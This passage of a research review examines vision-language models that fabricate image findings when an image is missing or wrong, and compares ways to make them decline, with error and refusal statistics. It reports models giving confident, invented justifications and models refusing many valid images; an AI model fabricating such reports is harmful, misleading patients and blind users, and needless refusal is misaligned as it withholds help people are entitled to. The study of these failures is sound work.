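| GPT-5-mini | 88.0 | 79.5 | 8.5 | about 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7 | 81.3 | 2.4 | 1 or 2 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 55.3 | 27.9 | about 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8 | 77.2 | 5.6 | about 3 |

Felizzi and colleagues chose questions that explicitly require the image, but three of the models still answered more than three quarters of them correctly without it. As with other medical tests, the models could evidently work out many of the answers from the text. People who sat the exam in 2024 averaged 74.8%, but that was on the whole exam rather than these 60 questions, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

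The researchers interpret GPT-4o's large drop as the strongest evidence that a model relies on the image, but they attribute most of the drop to refusals, which weakens this interpretation. A model that refuses to answer whenever the image is blank will lose many marks, even if it could have guessed the answers from the text. Always guessing will keep the drop small, even for a model that examines every real scan closely. The drop therefore reflects both a model's use of the image and its willingness to guess. For a hospital, refusing is still the better behaviour, but it doesn't make GPT-4o better at reading scans. GPT-5-mini scored nearly five points higher with the real images.

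Each score is uncertain by about 7 to 11 points in either direction because there were only 60 questions. Repeating the questions ten times averages out the variation between a model's replies but adds no new cases. So the differences between the three smaller drops could easily be due to the choice of questions.

The explanations are more worrying than the scores. One question showed an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, from a patient with complete heart block. In this condition, signals from the upper chambers don't reach the lower ones, which beat on their own at a slower rate. When GPT-5-mini was given the blank placeholder instead of the ECG, it reported a slow heartbeat with the upper chambers beating faster than the lower ones, chose the right answer and justified fitting a pacemaker.

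A cardiologist would find no mistake in this explanation, because what the model presented as a finding is close to the definition of complete heart block. The description would fit almost any patient with the disease and includes no detail that could only have come from this patient's tracing. If the case history had led the model to the wrong diagnosis, it could have defined that disease just as fluently.

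When asked about a heart attack in the front wall of the heart, several models described ECG findings from the same blank placeholder, and their descriptions matched different answer options. A reader who compared the descriptions would see that something was wrong, but a patient's record normally contains only one report.

Felizzi and colleagues also found that a model sometimes gave the same answer for two different images and supported it with contradictory descriptions of what they showed. They suggest that the model chose the answer first and found visual reasons afterwards. The examples fit that explanation, but the model's written reasoning can't establish which came first. In other cases the answer changed with the image, but the explanation was just as confident and detailed. They found these patterns in all four models by reading the explanations, and they give examples but no count,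 so the study shows that convincing false findings occur but not how often.

### A thousand diagnoses from no image

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro about a chest X-ray, a brain scan, an ECG, a tissue slide and a photograph of skin without providing the images. Its diagnoses, 200 for each type of image, show the kind of error a reader would see.

Gemini named a disease more often than it reported a normal result. The most common diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and STEMI, a heart attack in which an artery to the heart is usually completely blocked and doctors have to reopen it as soon as possible. The researchers put replies in which Gemini noticed the missing image in a separate category, along with empty replies and refusals to diagnose for safety reasons. The size of this category therefore doesn't show how often Gemini noticed that the image was missing.

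These diagnoses can be called skewed only by comparison with something, and the right comparison differs between the five images. Laboratories mostly prepare tissue slides because a doctor already suspects a disease, so carcinoma may be a reasonable guess about an unseen slide. Melanoma is much harder to defend as a guess about a photograph someone takes of their own skin, since most marks on skin are harmless. Asadi and colleagues compare diseases with normal results, but not with how common each disease is among the people who would send such pictures.

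The practical concern doesn't depend on this comparison. A false report of STEMI would send someone to hospital for an emergency that doesn't exist. In a hospital, a cardiologist would look at the tracing before treating the patient and find that it was missing or showed something else. A person using the model at home has no such safeguard. Even so, false emergencies are probably easier to catch than invented normal results.

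### How a lost image gets through a pipeline

Suppose a hospital uses a chain of programs to write reports on chest X-rays. The first program fetches the X-ray from the archive, the second converts it to a format that an AI model accepts, and the model writes the report. A fourth program copies the diagnosis into the patient's record, and a fifth moves urgent cases to the top of a doctor's list.

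If the conversion fails, the second program may pass on a black picture, or only the question. The model then writes a report in the usual format. The fourth program confirms that the diagnosis field contains a valid diagnosis, and the fifth sorts the patient by that diagnosis. Each program works correctly on the input it receives, but no program after the model receives the picture, so none can detect that it was missing. Asadi and colleagues call this a silent failure, and warn that an invented finding could spread through later programs and reports into clinical decisions.

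Later steps can also remove a warning the model gave. In the ECG electrode case, GPT-5-mini's explanation included the words "NO IMAGE!", but a program that copied only the chosen answer into a record would drop them. A program with a field for the diagnosis but none for comments would likewise drop a sentence of doubt at the end of a report. Having a second language model review only the text of the report wouldn't help much, because an invented report can be medically consistent throughout.

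Routine quality checks may miss the problem too. Imagine that the hospital processes 10,000 X-rays a month, the chain loses 50 of the images, and the model writes a report for 30 of those. That is 0.3% of all reports, too few to change the overall accuracy noticeably. If radiologists compare a random 2% of reports with the original films, the chance that they pick at least one of the 30 is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

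Even then they might not notice anything. If 20 of the 30 reports say "normal" about patients whose lungs are in fact normal, the radiologists will mark those reports as correct. Only the other ten would look wrong, and the chance of picking one of them is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

So the fault could easily continue for months. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why checking finished reports is a poor way to find lost images.

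### Reports from users

All the medical examples so far are laboratory demonstrations in which researchers removed the images on purpose and no patient received the diagnoses. The Decoder, a technology news site, described a hypothetical case in which a failed upload leads to an urgent recommendation for a condition the patient doesn't have.

Software developers and users have reported similar failures in everyday programs. In the clearest case, from June 2024, a user, farnazj (2024), reported a problem with images in llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on a person's own computer. A collaborator on the project replied that its server didn't support images at the time and that the model would answer "without looking at the image (so it hallucinates)".

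Two reports concern an add-on for Drupal, a system for building websites. The add-on writes alt text, the description that screen readers speak aloud for people who can't see a picture. Under a bug report by mgifford, another user wrote that the model Qwen3 produced a very long reply, reasoning repeatedly about what to do because no image was attached. When the user switched the reasoning off, the reply became short and ended with alt text for "a totally different image".

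In that case the model's reasoning did contain the warning, but a setting that made the output tidier removed it. Unlike the website's owner, the blind visitors alt text is meant for could not compare it with the picture.

In the other report, *Support uploaded images for Chat models implementation*, a user got an error message or wrong alt text when calling Gemini 1.5 Pro through the add-on. The same model described the same picture very accurately through Google's own website. This suggests that the problem was in the connection between the programs rather than in the model's ability to read the picture, but it doesn't prove that the picture was missing.

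The cause is less certain in a more recent case. In *Kimi K3 image recognition hallucinates in Cursor*, a user of the AI coding program Cursor attached a screenshot of a page from a code-sharing site and asked the model to report only what was visible. The model described a Windows command window that was trying to reach Google. When asked to look again, it described a competition leaderboard, with invented usernames and scores. Kimi described the screenshot correctly on its own website. Cursor may have lost the image, sent a different one or damaged it on the way, but the user's report doesn't establish which.

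Some programs add another step where an image can be lost. In *Cursor detects attached images but cannot read their contents*, a user complained that the program recognised an attachment but then searched the project's files for a text description of it. Someone replied that helper models can write descriptions for models that can't take images. The main model then has only the text, like a reader of a report. If the helper invented a screenshot, the main model would have no picture to check it against.

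Individual complaints like these can't show how often images go missing, in medicine or elsewhere. They are also unrepresentative, because several of these users had the picture in front of them and noticed that the description didn't match. When one program sends an image and another reads the answer, nobody makes that comparison, so the same kind of failure is unlikely to produce a complaint.

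## Ways to make models decline, and what they cost

Unusable images are easiest to catch in the program that sends them to the model. Unlike most readers of the finished answer, that program has the image file, and it can run simple checks before the model writes anything.

### Checking the file

Counting the images in the outgoing request catches a missing image but not a black frame, so the program also has to look at the pixels. If n pixels have values x between 0 (black) and 255 (white), with an average of m, then

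spread = √( Σ (x − m)² ÷ n )

The pixel values in a plain black, white or grey frame have a spread of zero. Compression can leave a few stray values, so the cut-off should be slightly above zero.

Noise passes this check because its spread can match that of an ordinary photograph, as with the noise Hong and Quan used, which has a spread of about 50. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, because they belong to the same wall or face, while in this noise they differ by about 56 levels on average. A check on the differences between neighbouring pixels would detect this noise.

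These checks can also reject good pictures. A photograph of a white wall has almost no spread in its pixel values, but someone may need it to show that the wall has no cracks.

Blur is harder to handle because the acceptable amount depends on the question. A sharpness limit strict enough for reading licence plates would also block images that are clear enough to show whether it was day or night.

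Checking an image's pixels can't show that it is the wrong image, because another patient's X-ray can be just as clear. A hospital program can instead compare the patient number stored with the scan to the one in the request. This works only if both numbers are correct, and a user's screenshot usually has no patient number stored with it.

### Comparing answers with and without the image

Asadi and colleagues suggest removing the images and checking whether the model's answers to a given type of question change. If they hardly change, the model isn't basing those answers on the images.

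They propose this for a type of question, and it would work less well for a single answer. A model that looks carefully at a photograph of a yellow banana will answer "yellow", as it would without the photograph. Nor does a changed answer guarantee that the image supports it. When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the right image with a wrong one from the same field, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reply changed for 87% of 500 questions, yet it still had a mirage rate of 37% on such images.

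The comparison is therefore better for testing a system before anyone relies on it than for checking each answer as it arrives. It also requires running the model at least twice per question.

### Gates that match the image to the question

A *gate* scores each input and declines on the model's behalf if the score is too low. Ahmed and colleagues tried eight published detectors as gates. The best one that needed no extra training used SigLIP, a separate model that learned to match pictures with text. SigLIP converts the image into a vector u and the question into a vector t, and the gate computes

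match = (u · t) ÷ (|u| × |t|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and lower if they don't.

In the held-out test, a randomly chosen valid image scored higher than a black frame 99% of the time and higher than a wrong image from another field 96% of the time, but higher than a wrong image from the same field only 82% of the time. The gate can detect that a travel receipt doesn't belong with a question about lungs, but another patient's chest X-ray matches the question nearly as well as the right one, and a blurred X-ray probably would too.

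The table compares several methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All values are percentages. The mirage rates are based on 1,500 inputs with black frames or wrong images, and the other two columns are based on 500 valid images.

| Method | Mirage rate | False abstention | Correct on valid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 44.7 | 1.6 | 55.2 |
| Gate comparing ten answers | 27.7 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Gate using SigLIP | 6.0 | 25.8 | 38.4 |
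| Gate using a probe on internal states | 5.4 | 38.2 | 40.2 |
| Instruction to abstain | 7.0 | 38.0 | 41.0 |
| Asking first whether the image supports an answer | 0.8 | 71.4 | 24.2 |
| Adapter trained to decline | 6.1 | 22.2 | 51.8 |

The gate that compares a model's ten answers to the same question declines if they differ too much in meaning. It did badly, perhaps because a model can give the same made-up answer all ten times.

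The SigLIP gate prevented about as many mirages as the trained adapter, but it lost far more correct answers. A gate can only withhold answers the model would have given, and SigLIP's score measures whether the picture suits the question rather than whether the model will answer correctly. About 52% of the answers that passed the gate were correct, compared with 56% for the released model and 67% for the trained adapter.

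A gate also lets through any mirage about an image it accepts, so it works best with a model that produces few mirages. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest mirage rate of the ten models tested. Ahmed and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the other models, using the full version of their training, and set the gate to refuse as many valid images as the trained model did. This was possible for 13 of the 15 combinations of model and training run. The trained model had a clearly lower mirage rate in nine of them and the gate in one, while neither was clearly lower in the other three.

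### Asking the model to abstain

An instruction to abstain needs no extra software or training. In the same test, it cut the mirage rate from 44.7% to 7.0% but raised the rate of false abstention, where the model refuses to answer about a good image, from 1.6% to 38.0%.

The more demanding prompt made the model judge whether the image supported the question before answering. This almost eliminated mirages, but the model then refused 71% of valid images, so its judgement was evidently much too strict.

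These results come from one small open-weight model and one wording of each instruction, but they show that a low mirage rate means little unless the prompt is also tested on valid images.

### Describing the picture first

Another approach is to have the model describe the image before it reads the accompanying text, so that the text can't influence the description. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested this on 499 images of odd scenes and 499 ordinary photographs, each paired with a question and a sentence of text. For the odd scenes, the false version of the text gave the answer that common sense suggests but the picture contradicts.

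Their method calls the model twice. In the first call, the model gets the picture and the question and writes a description with a confidence score. In the second, it gets the question, the description and the accompanying text, but not the picture, and writes the final answer. If the description has a high confidence score and contradicts the text, the model is instructed to favour the description.

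GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% when it received the odd picture and the false text together, and 84.2% with the two-call method. Much of the gain came from splitting the task in two. When the task was split but the model could still read the false text while writing its description, it scored 63.7%, so hiding the text added about 20 points.

The two-call method helped five of the six models but lowered Qwen3-Instruct's score from 77.8% to 68.0%. The size of the gain also depended on which model wrote the false text, which was originally Gemini. When GPT-4o rewrote the sentences for 100 of the odd pictures, GPT-5.1 already scored 68% when it read everything at once, and the two-call method raised that only to 85%. The other three models tested on the rewritten sentences did better without the method.

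All of these pictures show a scene, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model will decline to answer. A model that describes the picture first might well mention that a frame is black. But it reads the question before it writes the description, and a question about a fracture could prompt it to describe a fracture that isn't there. The second call doesn't receive the picture, so it couldn't catch the error.

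Another problem is the rule that lets the second call rely on the accompanying text or general knowledge when the description reports that the evidence isn't visible. In a hospital, that could turn an accurate report of a black picture into a diagnosis based on the case history. To prevent this, the rule would have to require the model to decline instead.

### Contrastive decoding

Visual contrastive decoding, the method from Leng and colleagues that uses noisy images, changes how a model picks each word. The model computes its predictions twice, once for the image I and once for a distorted copy I′, and gives each possible next token w the score

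score(w) = (1 + α) × log p(w | I, **q**) − α × log p(w | I′, **q**)

The number α sets the strength of the correction. The method converts the scores back into probabilities and discards any token that, given the real image, is much less probable than the most probable one, so the subtraction can't promote implausible tokens.

Suppose a slightly dark photograph shows a green banana. The model gives "yellow" 60% and "green" 40%. With the distorted copy it relies more on its language prior and gives "yellow" 85% and "green" 15%. If α is 1, the new weights are

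yellow: 0.60² ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.42

green: 0.40² ÷ 0.15 ≈ 1.07

After rescaling, "green" has a probability of about 72%. The photograph had raised the probability of "green", and the subtraction amplified that increase enough to change the answer.

A black frame has no such effect to amplify. If the frame and its distorted copy lead to the same predictions, the formula returns them unchanged and the model still answers "yellow".

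The method could even make a refusal less likely. In an invented example, a photograph is so blurred that the model is 40% likely to begin a refusal, and adding noise raises this to 70%. With α at 1, the weight of refusing is 0.40² ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.23 and the weight of answering is 0.60² ÷ 0.30 = 1.20, so the probability of a refusal falls to 16%. The formula would do this whenever distortion makes a refusal more likely, because it treats that increase as an effect of the distortion and subtracts it.

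Researchers also dispute whether contrastive decoding reduces hallucinations about valid images. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* attributes the method's better scores on POPE, a test with yes-or-no questions about objects, to two side effects. The subtraction pushes answers towards "yes", which helps a model that answers "no" too often. The rule that discards improbable tokens also makes the model choose its most probable answer almost every time, instead of sampling in proportion to the probabilities. Either effect could raise the score without improving the model's use of the image.

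### Training on images that don't support the question

Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training never covers blank or wrong images, so their training method, TIDE, includes them. They used each of 3,000 questions four times, with its own image, a black frame, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field, which makes 12,000 examples.

The first stage trains only the projector. For each question, the model computes how well the question matches five images: the right one, the two wrong ones, and the right images for two other questions. The training lowers

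loss = −ln [ e^(s₀ ÷ 0.2) ÷ Σ e^(sₖ ÷ 0.2) ], summed over all five images k

where s₀ is the match for the right image, calculated like SigLIP's. If all five images match equally well, the loss is ln 5 ≈ 1.61. If the right image scores 0.5 and the others 0.3, it falls to 0.90. No answers are involved, so this stage can't teach the model to decline.

The second stage freezes the projector and trains an adapter in the language model. Each question contributes four losses in equal parts:

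loss = ¼ × (loss on the correct answer for the right image + loss on a refusal for the black frame + loss on a refusal for each of the two wrong images)

The refusal for a black frame gives the reason that the image is blank, and the refusal for a wrong image explains that it doesn't show what the question is about. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the first stage took about two hours on one GPU and the second took about half an hour.

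In the held-out test, the pooled mirage rate fell for all 15 combinations of model and training run, to between 2.9% and 18.1%. On black frames it was never above 1.1%. Most remaining mirages occurred with wrong images from the same field, where the rate was between 8.3% and 43.8%. Human labels also showed an improvement, with a rate of about 12% for one trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 39% for the released model.

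The refusals also extended to new material. Ahmed and colleagues retrained the adapter ten times, leaving out one field each time, and the mirage rate on the omitted field fell in all ten runs. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, the full method cut the rate from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy. Accuracy also hardly changed on HallusionBench, where the images are valid, so learning to decline doesn't seem to make a model better at reading images.

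They also retrained the adapter with some of the examples left out. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in percent.

| Training examples | Black frame | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | All three | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 44.7 | 1.6 |
| Valid images only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 96.4 | 0.0 |
| Valid and black | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 61.1 | 0.0 |
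| Valid and wrong, same field | 62.4 | 25.4 | 5.0 | 30.9 | 10.8 |
| Valid and wrong, other field | 67.8 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 41.1 | 2.8 |
| Valid and both kinds of wrong | 21.8 | 15.0 | 1.6 | 12.8 | 26.4 |
| All four | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 22.2 |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 77.3 | 0.4 |

Adding black frames to the valid training images solved the problem for black frames but barely helped with wrong images. A developer who tested this version only on black frames would see a perfect score, even though it did far worse on wrong images than the released model.

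The same row shows that training the model to refuse black frames caused no false abstentions. They appeared once the training included images that didn't match the question, especially ones from the same field. This makes sense, because a black frame is easy to recognise, while a model that has to check whether each chest X-ray matches the question will sometimes reject the right one.

The last row tests whether practice in refusing is enough. The model learned the same kind of refusal from unanswerable questions about valid images, but its mirage rate stayed at 77.3%, so the training examples have to link refusals to unsuitable images. The choice of unsuitable images seems to matter less, since randomly chosen ones gave an overall rate of 5.8%, about the same as the full set.

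The first stage seems to add little. In the training run behind the table, adding it left the mirage rate at about 6% but raised false abstention from 22.2% to 29.2% and lowered accuracy on valid images from 51.8% to 45.4%. The full method did slightly better than the adapter alone on MMStar. The larger evaluation didn't include the adapter alone for the other models, so the first stage may help those models more.

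### Adjusting how readily a trained model declines

False abstention varied greatly between training runs with identical settings. Four runs of the full method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced models that refused 3.5%, 23.8%, 25.0% and 7.1% of the valid images in the held-out test. For InternVL3-8B, the rate was 6% in the first run and 44% in the second, and accuracy was nearly 14 points lower in the second.

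Developers can correct much of this after training. Both refusal sentences begin with the same token, so Ahmed and colleagues added a number b to that token's score at the start of the reply, which multiplies the odds of starting a refusal by e^b. In one run of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they set b to about −1.79, dividing those odds by six. False abstention fell from 29.2% to 10.0% and accuracy on valid images rose from 45.4% to 54.0%, but the mirage rate also rose, from 6.0% to 10.3%.

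Two runs that had looked different had similar mirage rates when they refused equally often. The training runs therefore differ mostly in how readily the model declines, and less in how well it separates good images from bad ones. The SigLIP gate on the released model also had a mirage rate of 10.0% at 10% false abstention, but its accuracy was only 48.0%. For this model, the main benefit of training is more correct answers on valid images.

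### A training method that backfired

Hong and Quan tried to reduce invented answers with preference training, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. They built 3,087 pairs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In each pair, the preferred reply was the model's reply to the original photograph, and the rejected reply was its reply to a black frame. After training, the model committed to an answer on 99.7% of black frames, up from 45.8%, and its accuracy on real photographs fell by one point.

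Hong and Quan conclude that the model memorised the preferred text without making better use of the image. Their earlier labelling error suggests a simpler explanation, because they chose the training pairs with the rule that had counted refusals as fabrications. In their main test, this rule classified 72.4% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's cases as Visual Sycophancy, compared with 25.5% under the corrected rule. If the training pairs were similar, about two thirds of the rejected replies were refusals, and the training taught the model not to refuse.

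Correct labels might not have been enough, because the preferred reply in every pair would still have described a photograph. The model would have been trained on examples of what to avoid when given a black frame, but not on an example of a good refusal, which TIDE provides.

A second attempt trained the model to prefer successful step-by-step reasoning to invented answers. Accuracy on complex questions rose by 24 points, but overall accuracy fell from 72.1% to 61.4%. Accuracy on questions about whether an object was present fell from 85.4% to 46.3%, because the model had become too cautious. The model also said that absent objects were present in unrelated photographs 49.2% of the time, up from 15.1%. These failures show that training can easily make the problem worse, but they are weak evidence against preference training in general, since nobody has repeated the first experiment with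 correctly labelled pairs.

### Answering only some of the questions

Selective answering leaves the model unchanged and withholds its least reliable answers. Hong and Quan ranked answers about real photographs by LAD and VNS, the scores from their black-frame comparison, and kept the top half. The idea is that an answer deserves more trust if replacing the photograph with a black frame changes the model's predictions.

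Average accuracy across the nine models rose by 4.7 percentage points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 9.5 points, while Llama-3.2-11B-Vision did not improve and Pixtral-12B lost 0.7 points. VNS alone raised average accuracy by 4.1 points, so most of the improvement came from measuring how much the predictions depend on the image.

Declining also withholds many right answers. At the average accuracy of 71.3%, a model that answers 1,000 questions gets 713 right and 287 wrong. If it answers only the top-ranked half, at 76.0% accuracy, it gets 380 right and 120 wrong, so it loses 333 right answers to avoid 167 wrong ones. Withholding half the answers at random would have left about 144 wrong ones, so the ranking accounts for only about 24 of the avoided errors.

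This method should catch a black frame automatically, because comparing it with another black frame gives a score of zero, which puts the answer at the bottom of the ranking. An image unrelated to the question could still score well, because the model's predictions may depend heavily on it. The method also needs all the token probabilities, which most commercial models don't provide.

### When the refusals are worth it

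Suppose a system receives 1,000 images, of which 10 are black frames and 990 are valid. Averaged over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the full version of TIDE lowered the mirage rate on black frames from 73.9% to 0.4% and raised false abstention from 2.6% to 14.8%. It would therefore prevent

10 × (0.739 − 0.004) ≈ 7 fabrications

and add

990 × (0.148 − 0.026) ≈ 121 refusals of valid images

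That is about 16 extra refusals for each fabrication prevented, though the number depends partly on the judge. The judge given only the reply counts more refusals by the released model, on 7.3% of valid images, and by its count TIDE adds about 74.

The four runs behind the average also differ widely. They would add about 9, 210, 222 and 45 refusals, but each would prevent about 7 fabrications. If black frames were the only concern, a developer could train several times and keep the run that added the fewest refusals.

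A simple pixel check would be better still, because it would catch all ten black frames while refusing almost no valid images. The argument for training therefore depends on wrong images, which pixel checks can't catch. The table repeats the calculation for different kinds of bad image, using the averages for the four runs.

| The 10 bad images | Fabrications prevented | Valid images newly refused | Refusals per fabrication prevented |
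|---|---|---|---|
| Black frames | 7.4 | 121 | 16 |
| Wrong images, other field | 2.0 | 121 | 60 |
| Wrong images, same field | 1.3 | 121 | 92 |

The training helps least, relative to its drawbacks, with wrong images from the same field, such as another patient's scan. If the files have reliable labels, comparing the labels is probably a better defence.

How common bad images are matters just as much. If a share p of the images are black frames, TIDE is worthwhile when

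harm of a fabrication ÷ harm of a needless refusal > 0.166 × (1 − p) ÷ p

If one frame in 1,000 is black, a fabrication would have to be about 166 times as harmful as a needless refusal for making the model decline to be worthwhile. It would only have to be 1.5 times as harmful if one frame in ten is black.

In a hospital where a radiologist reads every scan anyway, a needless refusal may lose only the few minutes a draft report would have saved, while an invented normal report could delay treatment for pneumonia. Even a ratio of 92 might be acceptable there. It would be much harder to justify for a program that sorts holiday photographs, where a wrong label does little damage.

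A needless refusal does more harm when nobody else can look at the picture. If a blind person's photograph of a food packet is blurred, they can take another. But if the first photograph was fine, the model may refuse the second one too, and they would neither know what is in the packet nor be able to tell that the model was at fault.

Many of the extra refusals must have replaced wrong answers, because the four trained versions answered 49.1% of valid images correctly on average, slightly more than the released model's 47.0%. Part of that gain comes from practice with the questions, since the adapter trained only on valid images scored 56.2%, compared with 51.8% for the one trained on all four kinds.

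If most refusals are mistaken, people might also reasonably stop checking the file after each one. Among the 1,000 images, the trained model would refuse about 147 valid ones and nearly all 10 black frames, so about 15 out of 16 refusals would be mistaken.
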